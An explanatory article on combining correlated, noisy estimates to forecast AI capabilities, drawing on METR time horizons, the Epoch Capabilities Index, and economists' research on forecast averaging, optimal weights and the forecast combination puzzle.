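# Combining several noisy, correlated estimates to forecast AI capabilities

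## What is being estimated, and why use more than one measure?

Forecast combination means merging several imperfect estimates of one quantity into a single figure, usually by averaging them. Economists do this with projections of national output, and meteorologists do it with weather models. AI forecasters do it too, because every available measure of an AI model's capabilities has a sizeable error. Averaging removes part of that error, but it removes less when the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Most of the difficulty in combining forecasts comes from these shared errors.

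Late in 2026, a forecaster wants to know how capable the best AI model will be a year later. She has scores from a dozen benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), which rank the models differently, and two or three trend lines, which disagree. One trend line follows the length of task, in human working time, that the best models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, at first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) puts growth on METR's newer data at about ten times a year, with a return to a slower pace likely in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a human about one working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. If the forecaster starts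 from 40 hours and uses the older rate, she gets about 130 hours a year later, a little over three working weeks. With the newer rate, she gets 400 hours, or ten weeks.

### The target quantity and the errors around it

To forecast how capable AI will be, a forecaster must first choose one number to estimate, called the target quantity. Otherwise, she can't say whether an estimate is wrong. Defining this number takes care. For example, the answer to *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, is the highest score that the research organisation Epoch AI reports for any model as of 31 December 2026. Because Epoch AI may rescale its index before then, the rules say that the official year-end scores count, and that the person who settles the market may adjust them if their meaning has changed.

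An estimate is any figure that someone offers for the target quantity. Suppose the air in a garden is 20°C at noon, and five thermometers read 19.2, 20.5, 20.1, 19.6 and 20.9. Some are slightly too high and others slightly too low. Error that varies like this from one estimate to the next is called noise, and it tends to cancel in an average. The average here is 20.06, which is closer to the true temperature than any of the five readings.

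If the same five thermometers hung on a wall in full sun, which warmed each of them by four degrees, their average would rise to 24.06. Those four degrees are a shared error, the part of the error that several estimates have in common and that averaging does not remove. Adding fifty more thermometers to the same wall would not help. The readings would also be exactly as close together as they were in the shade, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The spread of a set of estimates is evidence about their noise, but not about an error they all share.

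Bias is a related idea, but it means error that repeats in one direction over many occasions, rather than error shared by many instruments. If the wall is sunny every noon, the thermometers read too high day after day, so they are biased. If the wall instead gets sun on some days and a cold draught on others, the thermometers still err together each day, but over a month their shared error has no particular direction. The difference matters little to someone who needs one forecast for one date, because that day's shared error affects the forecast in full either way.

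Scores on several AI benchmarks may agree because they all track the same capability or because they all share the same error. Their agreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

Statisticians therefore look at the correlation between the errors, written ρ, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical up to scale). The readings can be correlated even when the errors are not, since two good thermometers both rise every morning as the air warms. The more correlated the errors are, the fewer independent thermometers the row on the wall is equivalent to. That number is called the effective number of estimates, and a short formula relates it to ρ.

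### Why one benchmark misleads

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run it on many models and compare the scores, which are usually percentages. A forecaster who relies on a single benchmark runs into four problems.

Many benchmarks contain few tasks. A model that would solve half of all problems of a certain kind can easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% on a set of 50, depending on which problems are chosen. A ten-point gap between two models on such a test may therefore be due to chance.

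Benchmarks also have a floor and a ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%, and a good model and a far better one both score 100%. Scores distinguish between models only in the middle of the range. AI models improve so quickly that they soon pass through the middle, and the benchmark is then saturated, meaning the best models all score near the top and further progress barely changes their scores. This especially distorts trend lines, because steady progress on a single benchmark appears as a flat stretch, then a steep rise, then another flat stretch. A forecaster who extends the steep rise soon predicts scores above 100%, and one who extends the final flat stretch concludes that AI has stopped improving.

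Some questions are faulty. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and puts the error rate in its first version at 43% for the three easier tiers and 40% for the hardest. If 40% of the problems are faulty, a flawless model could score only 60%, so Epoch AI rescales the results to make the highest possible score 100%. A raw score of 45% then becomes 75%. Faulty questions lower every model's score, so comparing more models does not reveal them.

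Finally, developers can tune a model to a benchmark. Epoch AI warns that this leads to overestimates for some models, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) do it more aggressively. If so, the real gap in capability between open and proprietary models may be wider than the gap in their scores. Developers can also choose which of their results to publish, so outsiders have a reason to run the tests themselves.

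### Two measures that run for years

Two measures have lasted long enough to show a trend, and forecasters rely on them heavily. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. It then runs the AI model on each task six times, fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

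A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people METR hires, who are new to the project and know nothing of the code beforehand.

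Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but in practice the task suite limits how long a horizon can be measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of the interval is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval for this one model spans about 15 months of progress.

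In May 2026 METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had then. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include some that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure of about a working week (40 hours) comes from this update, as does a doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) of roughly 3.6 months. Both are second-hand press figures without an interval, and the interval was wide at 12 hours, so 40 hours is only a rough starting point for a forecast.

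Even when a time horizon is measured well, equal multiples of it need not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in that lower range may result from using human time as the measure of ability.

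The other long-running measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. This number estimates the model's latent capability, which analysts cannot observe directly and must infer from test results. Epoch AI fits the ECI jointly to 59 benchmarks and reports it for 264 models, excluding any with fewer than four scores. The benchmarks range from easy old ones that distinguish between weak models to hard new ones that distinguish between strong models, so the index can keep rising after any one benchmark saturates.

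The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. In April 2026, traders on Manifold put the odds that the best score at the end of the year would be below 155 at under 2%.

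The two measures can disagree about the same model. Mythos Preview reached METR's 16-hour limit, and some observers declared the chart broken, but Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points to a graph on which the model is not far off the ECI's trend. The disagreement could come from noise at the edge of METR's suite, or from a real advance in software work, which makes up most of METR's tasks and only part of the ECI. When the two measures agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's time horizons are one of the 59 inputs to the ECI.

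The measures may also share a bias. Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this selects for well-defined work and makes models look more capable than they are on the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, when the best time horizons on benchmarks were days long. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths from internal use, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in what is being measured rather than an error. METR itself says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. This bias matters for predicting what AI will do in an office, but not for predicting next year's benchmark results.

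### What can be combined

Forecasters use "combining" for three different operations. The most basic one, used by the ECI, merges one model's scores on many benchmarks into an estimate of how capable that model is now. Using many benchmarks reduces the error that comes from which questions each one happens to include, but it doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as including mostly clean tasks.

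A forecaster can also combine several estimates of a rate of progress, but first has to check that they refer to the same thing. Epoch AI finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and cites a speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizons in October of that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a November 2026 report on Anthropic in which METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The 90% speed-up and the doubling are similar in size but measure different changes. Epoch AI compares the period after April 2024 with the years before it, whereas METR measures the change since a baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025. An average of the two would not describe either change. If both estimates are right, the later speed-up comes on top of the earlier one.

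The remaining operation merges finished forecasts, each with a date and a number. In April 2026, Manifold's odds for the year-end ECI record were 18% for 165 to 170, 28% for 170 to 175, and 26% for 175 to 180. These odds already pool many traders' views. The market copies a question from a forecasting survey by the group AI Digest, so a forecaster could average the survey's answer with the market's. Averaging would help less than if the two groups had formed their views separately, since both can look up the same Epoch AI chart. An error in the underlying benchmarks passes through the index and its trend line into every forecast made by extending that line.

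## How much does averaging help, and what do shared errors take away?

How much such shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging depends on the number of estimates and how closely their errors are correlated, and it can be calculated exactly.

### The error of an average

Suppose a forecaster has n estimates of the same quantity. Assume for now that the estimates are unbiased, so each one's error averages zero over many occasions, and that every error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance is the average squared error. Its square root, σ, is the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

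The error of the average is the average of the n errors. To find its variance, square the sum of the errors, take the expected value and divide by n². The squared sum contains n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average. It also contains n(n − 1) terms in which one error multiplies another, each worth ρσ² on average. This gives:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

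When ρ is positive, each estimate's error can be treated as the sum of a shared error with variance ρσ² and independent noise with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n estimates divides only the noise variance by n, so the variance of the average stays above ρσ² however many estimates the forecaster adds. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses this interpretation for economic forecasts.

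This table gives the standard deviation of the average's error:

| Error correlation ρ | Average of 2 | Average of 10 | Average of 100 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71σ | 0.32σ | 0.10σ | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81σ | 0.61σ | 0.55σ | 0.55σ |
| 0.7 | 0.92σ | 0.85σ | 0.84σ | 0.84σ |

Averaging ten estimates with unrelated errors cuts the typical error by about two thirds. When the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.7, averaging ten cuts it by only 15%, and adding ninety more barely helps.

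Most of the gain comes from the first few estimates. Averaging n estimates lowers the variance by σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/n), which approaches a maximum of σ²(1 − ρ) as n grows. Two estimates therefore achieve half of the maximum reduction, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. A higher ρ lowers the maximum but doesn't change these percentages.

How closely the estimates agree depends only on their independent noise. Their expected variance around their own mean is (1 − ρ)σ². The usual standard error divides this by n and takes the square root, so it omits the shared error. With ten estimates and ρ = 0.7, it is 0.17σ when the true standard error is 0.85σ, so the average looks about five times as precise as it is.

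### What economists have measured

Economists can measure ρ because they have decades of forecasts and outcomes to compare. Diebold and his co-authors used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, which had about 38 participants in a typical quarter. They estimated ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth, depending on the forecast horizon, and at 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five growth forecasts reduced the mean squared error to 84% of a single forecast's, and averaging fifteen reduced it to about 82%. For inflation, the figures were 66% and 61%.

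Recessions account for some of this. Forecasters tended to all overestimate growth as one began, most of all in the pandemic. Adding another economist who was just as surprised would not have helped much.

The formula fits the survey almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that the forecasters are equally good or that every pair is equally correlated. Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula also holds for unequal forecasters, provided that σ² stands for their average error variance and ρ for the average covariance divided by that variance. It then gives the error of a typical group of n forecasters, and some groups will do better than others. (Whether to give better forecasters more weight is a separate matter. If all the variances and correlations really are equal, no other weighting beats the plain average.)

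Errors correlate largely because forecasters share information and methods. Ideally, their forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the truth, but Wang, Hyndman and colleagues observe in *Forecast combinations* (2022) that this rarely happens. They conclude that combining forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy when the forecasts are built in similar ways from highly overlapping information.

### How many independent estimates is that worth?

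Another way to state the result is as a number of estimates. If m estimates had unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance derived above and solving for m gives the effective number of estimates:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent estimates approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, ten estimates are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred to just under 3.3, and the limit is 3.33. At ρ = 0.7, the limit is 1.4. The 38 economists in the survey are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters for growth and between 1.5 and 1.7 for inflation.

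Even a weak correlation between errors substantially reduces the benefit of averaging. At ρ = 0.1, ten estimates are worth only 5.3 independent ones, so it is risky to assume independence just because the errors look nearly unrelated.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, generalized the idea, focusing on errors that jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). They showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. They also derived upper limits on the precision of dependent sources and found that these limits "tend to be remarkably low".

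Their paper also considers what the information is worth to someone making a decision. If sources were independent, she could get as close to certainty as she liked by consulting more of them. With positive dependence, the value of each additional source can fall very quickly, and the total can level off well below the value of perfect information. At some point another opinion isn't worth its price, even if it comes from someone as good as the others.

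Six years later, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) explained this result geometrically in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*. They wrote that an additional, correlated expert contributes "usually very little". They also showed that the general formula gives bizarre answers when the errors are nearly exact combinations of one another. Suppose one forecaster's error is always exactly twice another's. Their errors have a correlation of 1, so no noise cancels in a plain average of the two. But doubling the better forecast and subtracting the worse one gives the exact truth every time. A formula that allows such weights would count these two forecasters as infinitely many. In practice nobody knows the errors well enough for this to work, so a very large effective number of forecasters is a reason to doubt the inputs.

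Advice on how many forecasters to consult has varied. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of the field, lists one study that recommended between 6 and 20, and another in which the first two or three forecasts produced most of the improvement. The equal-correlation formula partly reconciles these findings. Three estimates achieve two thirds of the possible reduction in variance, six achieve 83% and twenty achieve 95%, so the advice depends on how much the last few percent are worth. When Clemen and John Guerard compared econometric forecasts of gross national product with a simple extrapolation, they found one econometric forecast worth obtaining for the current quarter. For later quarters even that one added little, and getting a second did not appear worthwhile.

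Averaging can't remove shared error, so a larger group can do better with less accurate members if their errors are less correlated. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives the best mix of several types of forecaster. The most accurate type should be in the majority in small groups, but the type whose members share the least error should dominate in large ones. Suppose AI forecasters who extend benchmark trends have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, while forecasters who use a variety of other methods have a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.2. The average of three trend-extenders has a lower error variance than the average of three of the others (0.67 against 0.70). With four forecasters, the others have the lower variance (0.60 against 0.63), and with ten the gap is wider (0.42 against 0.55).

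The benefit of averaging also depends on what the forecasters have in common. For example, ten forecasters might each average 20 benchmarks with independent, equally large errors. Ten of the benchmarks are the same for everyone, and each forecaster adds ten that nobody else uses. Because half of each forecaster's evidence is shared, the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, and the average of their ten forecasts is only as accurate as the average of 1.8 independent ones. But the group has used 110 different benchmarks, and averaging those directly would be as accurate as averaging 5.5 independent forecasts. Averaging the forecasts does worse because it gives each shared benchmark ten times the weight of any other. When forecasters are willing to share their data, combining the data can therefore be much better than combining the forecasts.

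### Bias

All of this assumed that the errors average zero over many occasions. Without that assumption, the mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance now measures how far the errors vary around their own mean, and averaging reduces it as described above. The bias of an average is the average of the individual biases, so biases in opposite directions cancel. If one forecaster is typically 3 points too high and another 3 points too low, their average has no bias, but if both are typically 3 points too low, so is their average. *DICE* (2021), a paper on combining neural networks, gives a general formula that it credits to Ueda and Nakano. It expresses the average's expected squared error as the squared average bias, plus the average variance divided by n, plus (1 − 1/n) times the average covariance.

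Suppose ten forecasts of next year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index are each 3 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between their errors. A single forecast has a mean squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, or a typical miss of 5 points. Averaging all ten reduces the variance from 16 to 5.9 but leaves the squared bias at 9, so the typical miss falls to 3.9 points and bias's share of the squared error rises from 36% to 60%. Averaging an unlimited number of such forecasts would still leave a typical miss of 3.7 points. Once she has ten forecasts, the forecaster would do better to correct the bias than to look for more, if she has enough of a track record to know whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

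AI models used as forecasters show both problems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from different companies and are now well out of date. Spiro measured each error as the model's probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). On average, the models put the chance of a yes too high by 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14, so averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 0.11. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the models may have seen the answers in training, but the correlation was almost the same (0.78) after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely.

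The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' judgement was, because errors on yes-or-no questions correlate even among forecasters who made no mistakes in common. If an event has a 70% chance and then doesn't happen, everyone who correctly said 70% is wrong by 0.7 in the same direction. Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain the whole correlation, because the Metaculus community's forecasts had only about half the models' mean squared error on the same questions (0.08 against 0.16 to 0.18). Still, averaging the models probably helps more with estimating the right probability than the figure of 1.2 suggests.

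The two measured values of ρ also differ in whether they include constant bias. Spiro's correlation leaves it out, and he reports it separately. The economists' formula assumes that errors average zero, so any lasting bias the survey's forecasters share raises the estimate of ρ. Using that ρ and then adding a squared bias would count the same error twice.

### Why agreement between scores does not reveal ρ

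Spiro and the economists could calculate errors because they knew the outcomes. Analysts can't observe an AI model's true capability, so they can't subtract it from a benchmark score to find the error. They can calculate the correlation between benchmark scores across many models, but a high correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are accurate.

To see what is wrong with this, split each score into three parts:

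score = capability + shared error + noise

For example, a developer could introduce a shared error by training a model heavily on exam-style questions, which would raise its scores on every exam-style benchmark by more than its capability improved. We assume that the three parts vary independently from model to model, and that the noise on one benchmark is unrelated to the noise on another.

Now compare two sets of ten benchmarks. The columns for the three parts give their variances across models:

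| Set of benchmarks | Capability | Shared error | Noise | Correlation of scores | Correlation of errors (ρ) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| Large shared error | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.2 |

Two benchmarks in the same set have capability and shared error in common, so the correlation between their scores is the fraction of total variance that comes from those two parts. This is (9 + 0)/10 = 0.9 in the set without shared error and (4 + 5)/10 = 0.9 in the set with it. The benchmarks' errors consist only of shared error and noise, so the correlation between them is 0/(0 + 1) = 0 in the first set and 5/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.83 in the second.

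Averaging all ten scores leaves an error variance of 0.1 if the scores have no shared error and 5.1 if they have a large one. Differences in capability account for 99% of the variation in the average in the first case and only 44% in the second. The scores have the same variance and the same correlations in both, so no calculation based on those figures can distinguish the two cases. Testing more models would only make the estimate of the 0.9 correlation more precise. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't help either, because they would also correlate at 0.9 with the rest.

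These are only two of many possibilities. The analyst knows that capability and shared error have a combined variance of 9, but any split between them fits the scores equally well. The error correlation could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and ten benchmarks could be worth as many as 10 independent ones or as few as 1.1. A lower correlation between scores would narrow this range, because under the same assumptions the errors can't be more correlated than the scores. If the scores correlate at only 0.2, the error correlation is at most 0.2.

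To learn more, the analyst needs evidence that doesn't share the suspected error. Suppose she suspects that training on exam-style questions has raised all ten scores, so she measures how well the same models do real office work. If this measure has a noise variance of 1 and tracks the same capability, it should correlate at 0.9 with each benchmark when there is no shared error, but at only 0.57 in the set with the large shared error. A correlation of 0.9 would be good evidence that the benchmarks track capability, provided that the training hadn't also affected the office work. A correlation of 0.57 would be harder to interpret, because the office measure might be noisier than she assumed or depend on skills that the benchmarks don't test.

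## Should better estimates get more weight?

A plain average gives good and poor forecasts equal weight. If a forecaster knew how large each source's errors usually are, and how closely the errors of different sources are correlated, she could choose weights that are never worse than equal ones and sometimes far better. But she has to estimate these quantities from past errors, and the resulting weighted average is often less accurate than a plain one.

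### The best weights when the errors are known

Assume again that every forecast is unbiased, and let the weights add up to 1, which keeps the combination unbiased. If the errors are uncorrelated, the weights that minimise the error variance are inversely proportional to each forecast's own error variance:

weight of forecast i = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + ... + 1/σₙ²)

Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Their error variances are 1 and 4, so weighting each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its variance gives the better one a weight of 0.8 and the weaker one 0.2. The combination has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone and 1.25 for the plain average.

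Correlated errors call for different weights. Bates and Granger, whose 1969 paper set off the modern research on combining forecasts, derived the best weights for two forecasts with error correlation ρ:

weight of forecast 1 = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Forecast 2 gets the rest. If ρ = 0.8 in the example, the numerator is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the denominator is 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8. The better forecast gets a weight of 1.33 and the weaker one gets −0.33. The last three columns of this table give the error variance of each combination, which should be compared with 1 for the better forecast alone:

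| Error correlation ρ | Best weights | Best weights: variance | Weights 0.8 and 0.2: variance | Plain average: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 and −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 and −0.57 | 0.54 | 1.38 | 2.15 |

At ρ = 0.8, the plain average has more than twice the error variance of the better forecast alone.

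For more than two forecasts, put the error variances and covariances in a square table Σ, with the variances on the diagonal. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), which is mainly about adjusting a combination for its past misses, gives the classical solution:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

Here 1 stands for a column of ones. Each estimate's weight is its row sum in the inverse of the table Σ, divided by the total of all the row sums. The error variance of the combination is 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). The plain average is the best combination whenever all the rows of Σ itself have the same sum, which can happen even if the correlations differ from pair to pair.

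### Negative weights

A negative weight looks like a mistake because it can put the combined forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts. If the better forecaster expects next year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to be 170 and the weaker one expects 176, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 give a combined forecast of 168.

The weaker forecast is useful here because it tends to miss in the same direction as the better one, but by more. With these standard deviations and ρ = 0.8, when the better forecast is off by 1 point, the weaker one is off by an average of 1.6 points in the same direction. If the weaker forecast is higher, both are therefore probably too high. The best guess is that the better forecast is too high by a third of the gap between them, so the forecaster subtracts 2 points from 170.

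The weaker forecast gets a negative weight whenever its error moves more than one for one with the better forecast's error, that is, when ρ is greater than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) gives the same condition. In the example, the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.5, so the weaker forecast's weight is zero at ρ = 0.5 and negative above that.

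A plain average can be less accurate than the better forecast alone well before this point. With uncorrelated errors, this happens when the weaker forecast's error standard deviation is more than 73% larger. The threshold falls to 30% at ρ = 0.5 and to 11% at ρ = 0.8. However, the forecaster can only avoid this if she knows which forecast is better. Picking one of the two at random would give an expected error variance of 2.5, compared with 2.05 for the plain average.

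Negative weights also depend on the correlation staying the same. Suppose she sets weights of 1.33 and −0.33 because the correlation has been 0.8, and it then drops to 0.3. Her combination's error variance rises to 1.69, compared with 1.55 for the plain average and 0.99 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which ignore the correlation.

Many forecasters therefore forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to shrinking some of the variances and covariances and then allowing negative weights. In the example, the ban sets the weights to 1 and 0. Without the ban, the forecaster would choose the same weights if she believed the covariance was 1 rather than 1.6 and the weaker forecast's variance was 2.8 rather than 4. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed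 and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026), the ban introduces a small bias but makes the estimated weights much more stable when the forecasts are highly correlated.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle", the repeated finding that plain averages predict better than combinations with sophisticated weights. Wang and colleagues give examples from the M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 time series. An equally weighted combination ranked third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models ranked sixth for point forecasts overall. The method that came second in the competition estimated its weights from 42 features of each series. But it could learn how to do this from the whole collection, while most forecasters have only the record of the quantity they are forecasting.

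Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, tested ordinary regression weights on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. They used all 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast economic growth for more than 40 of the same periods. The estimated weights necessarily did better than equal ones on the data used to set them, but on new data the plain average did better in about half of the groups. The groups overlap heavily, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate tests would be, but it still gives a forecaster in this position little reason to estimate weights.

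The plain average has also done better with financial data. *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model* looks at a standard way to predict the volatility of the Dow Jones share index by combining the previous day's volatility with the averages for the previous week and month. Equal weights predicted much better than regression weights at all horizons and in different periods.

### Why estimated weights lose

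Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from a limited number of outcomes. They support this with simulations and a re-examination of one of Stock and Watson's studies.

Claeskens and his co-authors worked out the theory for two forecasts, f₁ and f₂. If the errors in the estimated weight w are independent of the forecasts, they increase the error variance of the combination by:

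var(w) × var(f₁ − f₂)

A wrong weight thus adds more error when the forecasts are far apart. Forecasters usually estimate the weights from the same data as the forecasts, so the weights and forecasts are not independent. The combination can then be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased, and it may be less accurate than some of them.

According to Elliott and Liao, under conditions that favour regression, estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the mean squared error above the lowest achievable level by a fraction (m − 1)/T of that level. Weighting therefore beats the plain average only if the plain average's mean squared error exceeds this minimum by a larger fraction.

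For example, suppose the weaker of two forecasts has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 2, and ρ is still 0.8. The best weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, which give an error variance of 0.968, compared with 0.993 for the plain average. The difference is about 2.5%, so the forecaster needs about 40 outcomes before she can expect estimated weights to match the plain average. Most of the professional forecasters in the survey resemble this pair more than the earlier one, because their error variances are similar and their errors are positively correlated.

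Elliott and Liao also looked for the case in which averaging equally accurate forecasters does worst compared with using the best weights, assuming that neither the correlations nor the best weights are negative. In that case, some forecasters are redundant. Suppose two forecasters have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. Two others each take the average of the first two forecasts and add enough independent noise to bring their own error variance up to 1. The average of all four has an error variance of 0.56, while the average of the first two alone has 0.5. It is best here to drop the redundant forecasts and weight the rest equally, which is simpler than estimating a separate weight for each forecaster.

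Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, arguing that the usual statistical tests often miss real differences between weightings. In one simulation where the best weights were 0.25 and 0.75, a test with fewer than 1,000 observations detected the advantage of estimated weights over equal ones less than half of the time. This may explain why studies so often find no significant gain from weighting, but it doesn't explain why the plain average sometimes has lower error. They propose fitting the forecasting models and the weights together, which isn't possible for someone who has only other people's finished forecasts.

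Researchers' choices may also exaggerate the puzzle. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that analysts usually remove poor forecasts before comparing methods, which leaves forecasts similar enough for equal weights to work well. They add that people tend not to emphasise the plain average's poor results.

### When weighting pays

Unequal weights help most when some forecasts are much better than others and a long, stable record shows which ones. Qian and colleagues give an extreme example in which one forecast comes from the correct model and the other is a historical average. Weighting the two equally adds error variance equal to a quarter of the variance that the correct model explains, however much data the forecaster has.

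They also distinguish between trying to match the best single forecast and trying to improve on all of them. The first goal needs much less data. With 5 forecasts and 100 outcomes, the formulas they report put the unavoidable cost of finding the best combination at roughly nine times the cost of matching the best forecast. (The formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

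Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, report a success for the more modest goal. They combined forecasts of US economic growth from many versions of one type of neural network. One of their rules puts all the weight on whichever version has had the smallest total error so far. Another gives every version some weight but quickly reduces that weight as the version's errors add up. Both had substantially lower squared errors than conventional combinations, including the plain average. The guarantees they prove for such rules weaken as the gap between the best and second-best forecaster narrows. In their simulations, the advantage over simpler combinations was also generally smaller when no version used the ideal predictor.

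### Medians, trimmed means and shrunk weights

Several methods reduce the influence of bad forecasts without estimating a full set of weights. Suppose five people forecast next year's highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 166, 168, 169, 171 and 191. The mean is 173, higher than four of the five forecasts. The median, or middle forecast, is 169. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest, which gives 169.3. A winsorized mean replaces each of those two with its nearest neighbour before averaging, so 166 becomes 168 and 191 becomes 171, which gives 169.4.

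Wang and colleagues report that studies disagree about whether the mean or the median is more accurate. One study they cite found that trimmed and winsorized means are especially attractive when the individual forecasts vary widely. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the median is less precise than the mean because it makes less use of the forecasts away from the middle. This loss of precision is small when most of the error is shared. With ten equally good forecasts and an error correlation of ρ = 0.7, using the median instead of the mean raises the error variance by about 2% at most.

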